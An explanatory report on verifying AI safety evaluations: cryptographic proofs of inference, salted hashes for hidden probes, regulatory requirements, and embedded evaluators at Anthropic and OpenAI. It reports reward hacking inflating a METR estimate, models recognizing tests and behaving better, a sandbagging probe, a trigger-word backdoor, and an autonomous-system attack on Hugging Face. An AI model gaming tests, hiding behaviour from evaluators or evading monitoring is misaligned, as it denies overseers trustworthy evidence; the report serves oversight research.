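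1. The prover adds up the two cases of *y*, leaving *x* as a variable *t*, and sends the result, 5*t* + 3. The verifier confirms that its values at 0 and 1, which are 3 and 8, add up to 11.
2. The verifier picks a random number for *x*, say 4. The formula gives 23, which is the new claim.
3. The prover sends the formula for *x* = 4, which is 7*t* + 8. Its values at 0 and 1 are 8 and 15, which add up to 23.
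4. The verifier picks a random *y*, say 5. The prover's formula gives 43, and so does *f*(4, 5).

To defend a false total such as 12, the prover would have to send a different straight line in step 1. Two different lines meet at no more than one point, so a number picked at random from a very large range will almost certainly reveal by the last step that the total is false. Sum-check saves little work in this example, but a formula with 30 variables has over a billion cases and needs only 30 rounds. Sum-check does not keep anything secret on its own, and Liang and colleagues use it for a model whose weights are public. A zero-knowledge system has to add a way of hiding the values.

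The arithmetic uses a finite set of whole numbers, whereas language models use floating-point numbers. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) explains that converting between them requires a lot of computation, especially for functions such as softmax, which determines how much each earlier word influences the model's output. Developers often convert the model's weights to whole numbers first. The proof then describes a slightly different model from the original, as with the compressed model in the enclave.

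### From 250,000 parameters to 13 billion

An early system for proving benchmark scores was designed to work with any type of model but could handle only very small language models. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) proposed proving each benchmark answer with a zkSNARK, a type of zero-knowledge proof that is short and quick to check, and bundling the proofs into a verifiable score. The slowest proof, for a language model with 250,000 parameters, took 46 minutes to generate and required a 219-gigabyte key, but checking it took less than three seconds. Each proof covered one token, so a 100-token answer would have needed 77 hours of computation, although many machines could share the work.

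Proof systems designed for language models can handle much larger models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) tested one of these systems, zkLLM, also from 2024, on Llama-2-7B. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) handles models with up to 13 billion parameters. Its proofs are for training, but they cover many of the same operations as answering a prompt.

| Measured by | Parameters | Time to prove | Time to check |
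|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | 250,000 | 2,781 seconds | 2.69 seconds |
| *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* | 7 billion | 388.3 seconds | 2.36 seconds |
| *zkLLMPoT* | 13 billion | 130.6 seconds | Under 0.5 seconds |

The rows cover different tasks, so they indicate scale but can't be used to rank the systems. The figure for *zkLLMPoT* is the sum of timings for separate operations on 512 tokens. It excludes the time needed to commit to the weights, which is another 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters, or about half an hour for the largest model.

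At 388 seconds per answer, proving the 60 outputs of the three-probe example would take about six and a half hours, and proving 100,000 outputs on the same equipment would take well over a year. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to monitor AI models in use, rates the method as still needing research and development and puts the overhead for the most advanced models at orders of magnitude above what is commercially viable. None of the four vendors examined in the survey sells such proofs.

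Researchers are trying to reduce the cost in several ways:

- *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer of a model separately, so that many machines can work at once. Its verifier also compares the commitment to the weights with the one announced for the model.
- *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes a spot check. The provider commits to every intermediate value and then reveals those along one path through the network. Checking takes 12 milliseconds, but the provider has to disclose the weights on that path.
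- *FlashProve-Next* (2026) has the provider seal its computation and prove only a sample of it. The design keeps the weights secret and works with ordinary floating-point numbers.

### What a valid proof leaves open

A commitment identifies a set of weights but does not show that they belong to the announced model. Liang and colleagues rely on a trusted registrar to link the two. Their proof also takes some of the model's intermediate values as given, so it does not yet cover a whole answer.

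*FlashProve-Next* cites a further problem from earlier work called Hollow-LLM. If the weights are secret, a provider can set many of them to zero or give them a simple pattern, so a nominally large model does the work of a small one. A proof that the answer came from the committed weights would still be valid. An evaluation of that hollow model would at least describe what users get if the public service uses the same commitment.

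The prover also chooses which results to prove. A developer could test a model on 1,000 prompts and publish valid proofs for only the 900 safe answers. To prevent this, the evaluation digest has to identify the full set of prompts in advance, and the verifier has to require a proof for each.

### Why evaluators hide probes

Publishing an evaluation's probes lets developers train a model to pass them without making it safer in general, but keeping them secret prevents anyone else from rerunning the test. *AI Evaluation Authorities* (Chadda, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) proposed that a trusted organization hold the test data. Developers would submit their models and receive only summary findings, because detailed results could help them tune a model to the test. Readers would have to trust the organization completely, since they could not rerun the test themselves.

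Version 1.0 of AILuminate, a chatbot safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, came out in December 2024 with 12,000 practice prompts for developers and 12,000 hidden prompts for official grading. Comparing a model's results on the two sets can reveal overfitting. If a model fails 1% of the practice prompts and 5% of similar hidden ones, its developer has probably tuned it to the practice set. But outsiders still can't check the 5% figure, because they can't see the hidden prompts.

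A hidden probe also reaches the developer when an evaluator sends it to a model on the developer's servers. The evaluator can require a promise not to keep the prompts, or run the model elsewhere, as Chadda and colleagues propose. An enclave avoids the problem without either party giving its secrets to the other.

### IBIB: a public procedure with sealed tasks

IBIB, also written IB², tests AI systems on office work with spreadsheets, documents and databases (Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan, 2026, *IB²*). It separates the public and secret parts of the test in unusual detail. A safety evaluator could use the same arrangement, though IBIB does not itself measure safety.

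The procedure, scoring formulas, record schemas, checking software, list of runs and overall results are for public release. The 128 tasks, the correct answers and the evidence from each run stay sealed. According to the paper, others can dispute the procedure or apply it to different tasks, even if they reject the published scores.

A manifest lists the SHA-256 hash and size of every task, answer and scoring module. Any material change requires a new version and a recorded review. Each run's plan includes the manifest's hash, so two runs with the same hash should have used the same sealed tasks. The paper also promises that correct answers and scoring rules will never be changed after a system's response has been seen.

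The list of runs is a partial defense against selective reporting. Of the 17 runs listed, the authors published 11, replaced four and stopped two early. All four replacements raised the score, by 5 to 48 points. The reasons included an unstable connection and a limit on the number of images, and the authors state that they did not use the correct answers in deciding. Readers can see this pattern, but they cannot see the evidence behind those decisions.

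Two of the replaced runs show that a model's weights are not enough to identify the system being tested. The same version of Qwen3.6-27B scored 26.12 with one hosting provider, 62.25 with another and 68.27 with a third. Each provider had only one run, so chance may explain some of the difference. But the first provider accepted only four images per request, although the test could send 13, and the second cut off long answers. An evaluation digest should therefore include the hosting provider and its limits as well as the model's hash. IBIB does not name the third provider because that provider's terms of service prohibit benchmarking.

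All the authors work for Iterate.ai, which sells AI systems to businesses. They tested none of their own products, but they wrote the tasks and answers and decided when to use the tasks held in reserve. They concede that a private test is "unfalsifiable by the reader".

### Seven invented tasks and what they miss

Stenstrom and colleagues published seven invented tasks, one for each part of the benchmark, to let outsiders check the scoring. Each comes with its data, the correct answer, a sample response and the score that response should get. In one, the correct total is 12.4 million and the response gives 12.45 million. The tolerance is 0.01, so the response loses all 45 points for the total and scores 55 out of 100.

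In another, an AI agent must check whether an incident is overdue before opening a support case. The sample response opens the case first, so it scores only 45 even though every field in its final answer is correct. Three of the seven responses score 100 and four score less, so a program that gave every response full marks would fail.

The invented tasks are simpler than the sealed ones. Each has three to five checks, compared with five to 16 in a sealed task, and the points follow different rules. None includes a check that compares whole tables, though the sealed set has 24 of these. A scoring program could therefore score all seven invented tasks correctly and still give wrong scores on the sealed set.

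They also do not test hashing, which the paper specifies ambiguously. Its algorithms apply JCS before hashing, but an appendix describes JSON with sorted fields and no extra spaces, and refers to a Python option. Four of the systems ran at a temperature of 1.0, which Python writes as "1.0" and JCS writes as "1", so two careful programmers could compute different hashes for the same run. A published test vector with a temperature of 1.0 and its expected hash would show which format to use.

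### Committing to hidden probes

A hash can fix a hidden probe just as a commitment fixes a model's weights. South and colleagues suggested publishing the hash of a private benchmark so that readers could tell whether two models were given the same test. An Attestable Audit also includes the hash of the tests in its attestation.

A hash of the whole file is enough for that purpose, but separate hashes let the evaluator reveal one probe without exposing the rest. The evaluator first adds a long random number, called a salt, to each probe so that nobody can confirm a guess at a short prompt by hashing it. The hash should also cover the scoring rule and any reference answer, so that the evaluator cannot change them later. Before testing begins, the evaluator publishes the list of hashes and gives a dated copy to someone else.

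The evaluation digest then has to contain a result for every hash on the list, which prevents an evaluator from dropping an inconvenient probe unnoticed. The evaluator could still invent results, so the list works best with an enclave or another way to verify the run.

Outsiders can also inspect a sample. Suppose an evaluator has committed to 1,000 probes and 100 of them are faulty. If someone else picks 30 at random and the evaluator reveals them, there is about a 96% chance that at least one is faulty. Those 30 are no longer secret, so the evaluator has to replace them in the next version. The evaluator can also reveal probes as it retires them, which lets others rerun old evaluations if the model is still available.

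A public conformance corpus can test all of this with invented probes. It would include the salts and the expected hashes, so that programmers could check every step. For a suite of three invented probes, the vectors might be:

| What the verifier receives | Required outcome |
|---|---|
| A digest with three results and the list of three hashes | Record intact, scores not checked |
| The same, plus the text and salt of p2 | p2 matches its hash, scores not checked |
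| The same, but with one word of p2 changed | Reject: p2 does not match its hash |
| A digest with results for p1 and p3 only | Reject: missing probe |

The first outcome matters most for real sealed tests. A verifier that reported only "accept" would imply that it had checked the scores, even though it had received neither the probes nor the outputs.

A specification could also combine the invented vectors with an enclave. Outsiders would test a public scoring program on the vectors and record its hash. The enclave would then run the same program on the real outputs and attest to both the hash and the score. This would give the outsiders good reason to believe that the program they tested had scored the hidden outputs.

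Hashes and test vectors cannot show that the hidden probes are good. An outsider still has to trust that the probes cover the harms the evaluator claims, that the reference answers are correct, and that nobody gave a favored developer early access. A second organization can examine the sealed file under a confidentiality agreement and publish its findings with the file's hash, so readers know exactly which set of probes it examined.

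## Third-party evaluation in 2026: what rules and evaluators ask for

None of the main rules on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) requires developers to publish results that an outsider can recompute. The rules call for tests, records and summaries, and most of the detail goes to regulators. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave outside evaluators much deeper access, but both companies can keep some evidence out of the published reports.

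### What the EU and California require

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets the strictest duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Article 55 requires their providers to evaluate them with standardized protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and to document adversarial testing. Annex XI also requires a detailed description of the evaluation methods, criteria, metrics and results. Providers must give this documentation to the EU's AI Office or a national authority on request, but the act does not require them to publish it.

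The EU's code of practice for these models is voluntary, but providers can use it to demonstrate compliance with the act. According to *Best Practice*, a guide from a group of governments called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the code requires signatories to show that evaluations are valid and reproducible. Signatories send the AI Office a report on each model, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

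Five samples can show an official what a test was like, but they cannot confirm a score. If a model fails 5% of attempts, five random outputs will include no failure about 77% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more samples, but the public gets at most a summary, from which the company may remove sensitive commercial information.

The code also calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access to models, but Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that it does not specify what that means in practice. They add that evaluators often get limited access, information and time.

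California's frontier AI law, SB 53, passed in 2025. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify* that under the law, companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies get the power to verify the companies' claims. The law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

When a large developer releases a new frontier model, SB 53 requires it to publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the role of any outside evaluators. The developer may redact these documents to protect trade secrets or security. If it does, it must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer could therefore be penalized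 for inventing a result, although a reader with only the summary could not detect the invention.

| Text | Status | What it covers | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law | Evaluation methods, criteria, metrics and results | Authorities, on request |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Model report with results and sample outputs | AI Office, with at most a summary for the public |
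| SB 53 | State law | Summaries of risk assessments and their results | The public, with redactions |
| International network's guide | Advice | Full logs, model version, code version and settings | The evaluator keeps them |

### What governments advise evaluators to keep

The guide in the last row comes closest to asking for what a verifier needs. A network of the European Union and nine countries, including the US, the UK and Japan, published it in July 2026 for third-party evaluators.

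The guide advises evaluators to keep full logs of the model's inputs and outputs, because an average score is not enough on its own. If a language model judged the answers, they should keep its logs too. They should also record the model's version and hosting provider, the exact version of the evaluation code, the prompt templates, and the settings for generating and scoring answers.

In the three-probe example, an evaluator who followed this advice would keep all 60 outputs and the scoring program, which is enough to re-derive the verdict. But the guide includes no recommendation to publish them. It also specifies no canonical form or rounding rule, so two evaluators could follow it fully and still produce records that no single verifier could read.

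It recommends tagging each log as a debugging run, a development run or a final test, which would work well in an evaluation digest. If the digest gave the number of runs under each tag, readers could see whether the publisher had chosen the best of, say, five final runs, provided the evaluator logged them all.

The other concerns prompts. Evaluators often adjust the wording or settings until a model performs well, and if they then report the score on the same questions, it will be too high. The network suggests using 70% to 80% of the questions for tuning and saving 20% to 30% for the final score. The publisher could list the identifiers in each group in a digest. A verifier would reject any record in which a probe appeared in both groups, and one invalid test vector could check that the verifier rejects such records.

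However, the guide doesn't cover most safety tests. It covers automated tests, mostly of capability, and excludes attacks on a model's safeguards, tests of AI agents, and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. It would therefore exclude garak's jailbreaks and the agent evaluations in EIO-Agents, although the network notes that many of the guide's practices also apply to agents.

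### METR's access to Anthropic

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company says it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Evaluators can see that information and publish their reasoned conclusions instead.

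*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what the six METR staff working there publish. Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). METR worked under tighter terms earlier in the year for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. It wrote a private report for each participating company, and the company then approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

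METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, 2026, examines in detail how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. It opens with a summary of the redactions. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose this, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

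Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf on December 4, saying the redacted material could accelerate other AI developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a copy in confidence by December 11 and arguing that a reason not to publish material does not justify withholding it from a parliamentary committee.

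METR could publish a hash of the full report alongside the redacted version without revealing the redacted text. Anyone who later received the full report could then confirm that it was the document METR had finished in November. Separate salted hashes for each redacted passage, like the ones proposed earlier for hidden probes, would let Anthropic release one passage at a time. The same method could work for the unredacted documents that SB 53 requires companies to keep for five years.

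Recomputing the conclusions would be much harder. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Recording failure counts in an evaluation digest cannot settle disagreements about what internal data show.

### OpenAI's four assessors

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-like access. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organizations. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) collects the terms and concludes that they fall short of Altman's promise.

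| Assessor | Subject | What outsiders can expect |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers | Two reports, with possible redactions |
| Goodfire | Training problems visible inside the model | Some findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | An account of failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed, if METR can publish it |
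| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A report on released models only |

Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits "meta-transparency" and describes it as an essential part of the pilot.

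Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is the most specific about its terms. Transluce staff will have six weeks with a handful of models and some of the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behavior. The pilot addresses whether those tests measure safety, which cannot be determined from any file format. At least one of the models is for internal use only, and Transluce cannot publish any results about it. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full findings.

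Transluce will also publish a list of the access it requested and whether OpenAI approved it, and will document its working conditions under AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. An evaluation digest could include this information as a separate block. A verifier could reject a digest without this block, though it could not check that the list was complete.

Some researchers consider the terms too narrow. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet.

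People familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies had tried to get significant control over what evaluators publish (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, 2026). One proposal would have stopped evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Such a rule would protect trade secrets, but different people would then assess each company, so a common record format would be more useful.

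Another restriction is the timing of publication. OpenAI's principles for outside assessors give a company time to fix problems before the findings appear, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). It is sensible to fix a serious vulnerability first, but if the company changes the model during that time, the published result describes a model no longer in use. The digest therefore needs the hash or exact version of the model tested.

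### A fixed test setup or a recorded one

One argument for a common specification is that it would make results from different evaluators comparable. The most direct way to do this is to test every model with the same software, tools and limits. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) argues that testing this way can understate what a model can do.

The argument concerns the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, stores its progress and lets it retry. A model may finish a long task in a harness that preserves its notes but fail in a simpler one. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 did better on simulated cyberattacks when the harness condensed earlier parts of a long session and kept the important details. In a similar evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by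 up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget tested.

OpenAI asks evaluators who test its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline through Codex, its own coding agent, and it has a commercial interest in that choice of harness. But a weak harness makes a model look less dangerous, so advice to use a stronger one can work against a developer's interest in appearing safe.

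OpenAI also accepts that a fixed setup is right for some purposes. METR estimates the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. It uses shared tasks and a small set of harnesses, so differences in scores are more likely to reflect differences between models. When METR expanded its tasks and changed its testing software, it reported the change and retested models under the new setup.

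The two sides can agree if the specification lets evaluators choose the setup but requires them to record it. The harness is part of the test even if no one standardizes it. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) similarly treats prompt formats, settings and execution context as "part of what is being measured". The international network wants every model in a comparison to be scored the same way, but allows prompts and settings to vary if the aim is to find out what each model can do.

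OpenAI's own list of what reports should contain would supply many of the fields. It includes the tested system, the harness, the tools, the number of attempts, the token budget, the cost, and the type of claim the test supports. (OpenAI makes this subject to security and confidentiality concerns.) A verifier could then check whether two records support the comparison that someone makes between them. These invented test vectors show how:

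| Stated claim | Difference between the two records | Required outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Model A beats model B under equal conditions | Only the model | Accept |
| Model A beats model B under equal conditions | Budgets of 10 million and 100 million tokens | Reject: different budgets |
| System A beats system B, each at its best | Different harnesses, both recorded | Accept |
| System A beats system B, each at its best | One record gives no budget | Reject: missing budget |

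The third row supports a claim about two whole systems. It would not show which model was better, because the harness might explain the difference.

If an evaluator corrects results by hand, recording the setup is still not enough to make them reproducible. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of its successes came from reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. Without those successes, the estimate was about 6 hours. An outsider who recalculated the estimate from the automatic scores would get 13 hours and might suspect METR of an error. The digest should therefore list each excluded success and the reason for excluding it, so that a verifier can reproduce both figures and a reader can dispute an exclusion.

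### Confidential access or repeatable tests

Some evaluators argue that the most important evidence never appears in test scores. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model, shortly before release, misses serious risks. A company may use a model internally for a long time before releasing it, and the safety of that use also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. Apollo's example is an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo concludes that a test of the final version could not have caught the problem because its cause arose much earlier in development.

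METR's work at Anthropic supports this argument. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR reached this view using a private version of the risk report and extensive non-public data. Someone with only a digest of public probe results, even a perfectly checkable one, would probably not have reached it.

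Supporters of repeatable tests can cite the same case, because readers have to take METR's reasons largely on trust. Anthropic and OpenAI also choose who evaluates them, and OpenAI has to approve individual Transluce staff members. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, thinks expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

The two kinds of evidence suit different claims. Strangers should be able to check a claim such as "the model failed three of 60 attempts", and access to the company's offices adds little beyond confirming that the run took place. Only people who have seen the company's monitoring can assess whether it would catch a model that tried to evade it. An embedded evaluator who runs probes could publish a digest for the probes, with hashes for any outputs that have to stay secret, and give expert judgments separately. Readers could then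 tell which conclusions they can check and which depend on the evaluator.

### When a model recognizes a test

A more basic objection is that a model's behavior in a test may be poor evidence of how it behaves in real use. A model with "evaluation awareness" can tell when it is being tested and may behave more safely then. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model capable of deception could look harmless in tests but act differently after deployment.

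A simple calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a model fails a share *f* of requests in real use, recognizes a share *a* of the test prompts, and never fails when it recognizes a test. The measured failure rate is then

*m* = (1 − *a*) × *f*

If *f* is 10% and the model recognizes half of the tests, the evaluator measures 5%. If the model recognizes all of them, the evaluator measures zero, and more tests of the same kind will not help. The outputs in the digest would still all be genuine, and the scores would be correct.

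OpenAI reports that Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would do badly on purpose if told that high scores might lead its developers to remove some of its knowledge or block its release. GPT-5.5 still answered correctly. But in 52% of these samples, its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, compared with none of the control samples. This suspicion makes the correct answers harder to interpret, though they are still reassuring. The international network adds that a model may recognize a test without mentioning it, and that researchers do not yet know how to measure this.

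Passing a test is limited evidence that a model is safe, even if the model never recognizes that it is being tested. A model that fails 0.3% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting through 1,000 independent attempts without a failure, so 1,000 attempts without a failure rule out failure rates much above 0.3% at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of one in a million would take about three million such attempts, and the result would apply only to prompts like the ones in the test. Su and colleagues' hidden instruction changed a system's behavior only after a trigger word, so any number of prompts without that word would have missed it.

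Behavioral tests are still useful despite these limits, but claims based on them should be narrower. A failure is strong evidence of a problem, because a model that gives dangerous advice when it detects signs of a test may well give it at other times too. A pass is much weaker evidence, so an evaluation digest should report "no failures in 1,000 attempts at these probes", with the probe suite's version, instead of "safe".

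Apollo proposes giving evaluators "white-box" access, meaning access to a model's internal workings. OpenAI already shares its models' reasoning with METR and Apollo where they need it to look for deception. A digest could record how many samples an evaluator checked for signs of awareness and how many had them. If the reasoning has to stay confidential, outsiders could recalculate the share of samples with these signs from the evaluator's labels, but could not check the labels.

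### Who would own the specification and pay for its corpus

Nobody appears to have taken on this job for AI safety results. In a written parliamentary answer for the Foreign Office, Elmore said the UK's AI Security Institute will publish details of new international technical standards for discussion before the G20 meeting in Miami (Reed and Elmore, 2026, *USA*). These standards may be related, but Elmore did not specify what they would cover.

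The first version of a corpus need not cost much. The corpora of Watts, Saidi and Sokolov each have fewer than 100 cases and are largely one person's work. The continuing work is more expensive. Maintainers must correct faulty vectors, answer questions about ambiguous rules, keep old versions available, and get someone independent to write a second verifier. This work is also harder to fund, because a well-maintained corpus attracts little attention.

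| Possible owner | Existing example | Likely source of money | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards body | IETF | Contributors and their employers | Slow decisions, unpaid maintenance |
| Government institute | NIST, UK AI Security Institute | Taxpayers | Changing political priorities |
| Industry group | MLCommons, AI Evaluator Forum | Members or donors | Influence of the largest funders |
| Single company | NVIDIA, ProofAgent.ai | The company | Rules that favor its own product |

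A standards body would give the specification the most legal weight. Under the AI Act, a provider that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers. The act's call for "standardized protocols" could then refer to something precise. But a standards body does not usually pay people to maintain test vectors. If the funding covered only writing the specification, the vectors could fall behind it, as the JEP tests did.

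Government institutes have the best record of long-term maintenance, but their priorities can change with the government. NIST has run its cryptographic testing program for three decades, and the UK institute maintains Inspect Evals. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes dropped "safety" from its name when it refocused on measurement.

An industry group could act faster and include the evaluators who would use the format. Transluce's pilot already uses AEF-1, although AEF-1 covers the conditions of an evaluation, not the results. The danger is that the companies with the most money are also the ones being evaluated. Transluce's agreement is a partial model for handling this. OpenAI pays for the computing, devices and workspace, but Transluce and its staff accept no payment for the assessment. Developers could likewise pay a fixed fee toward a corpus without any say over which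 vectors it contains.

A single company can publish a specification within weeks and pay for it from its own budget, as several did in 2026. But competitors later have to follow rules that suit the owner's software, such as including the program name in the hashed data, as EIO-Agents does. A company can also lose interest or change its business, although an open license would let others continue the work.

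The most workable arrangement is probably for a government institute to host the corpus and pay for its upkeep, while evaluators and developers of independent verifiers decide on changes. Once at least two separately written verifiers agreed on every test vector, a standards body could adopt the specification. Adoption would come last because the first outside implementation is likely to expose mistakes, and rules are harder to change after formal adoption.
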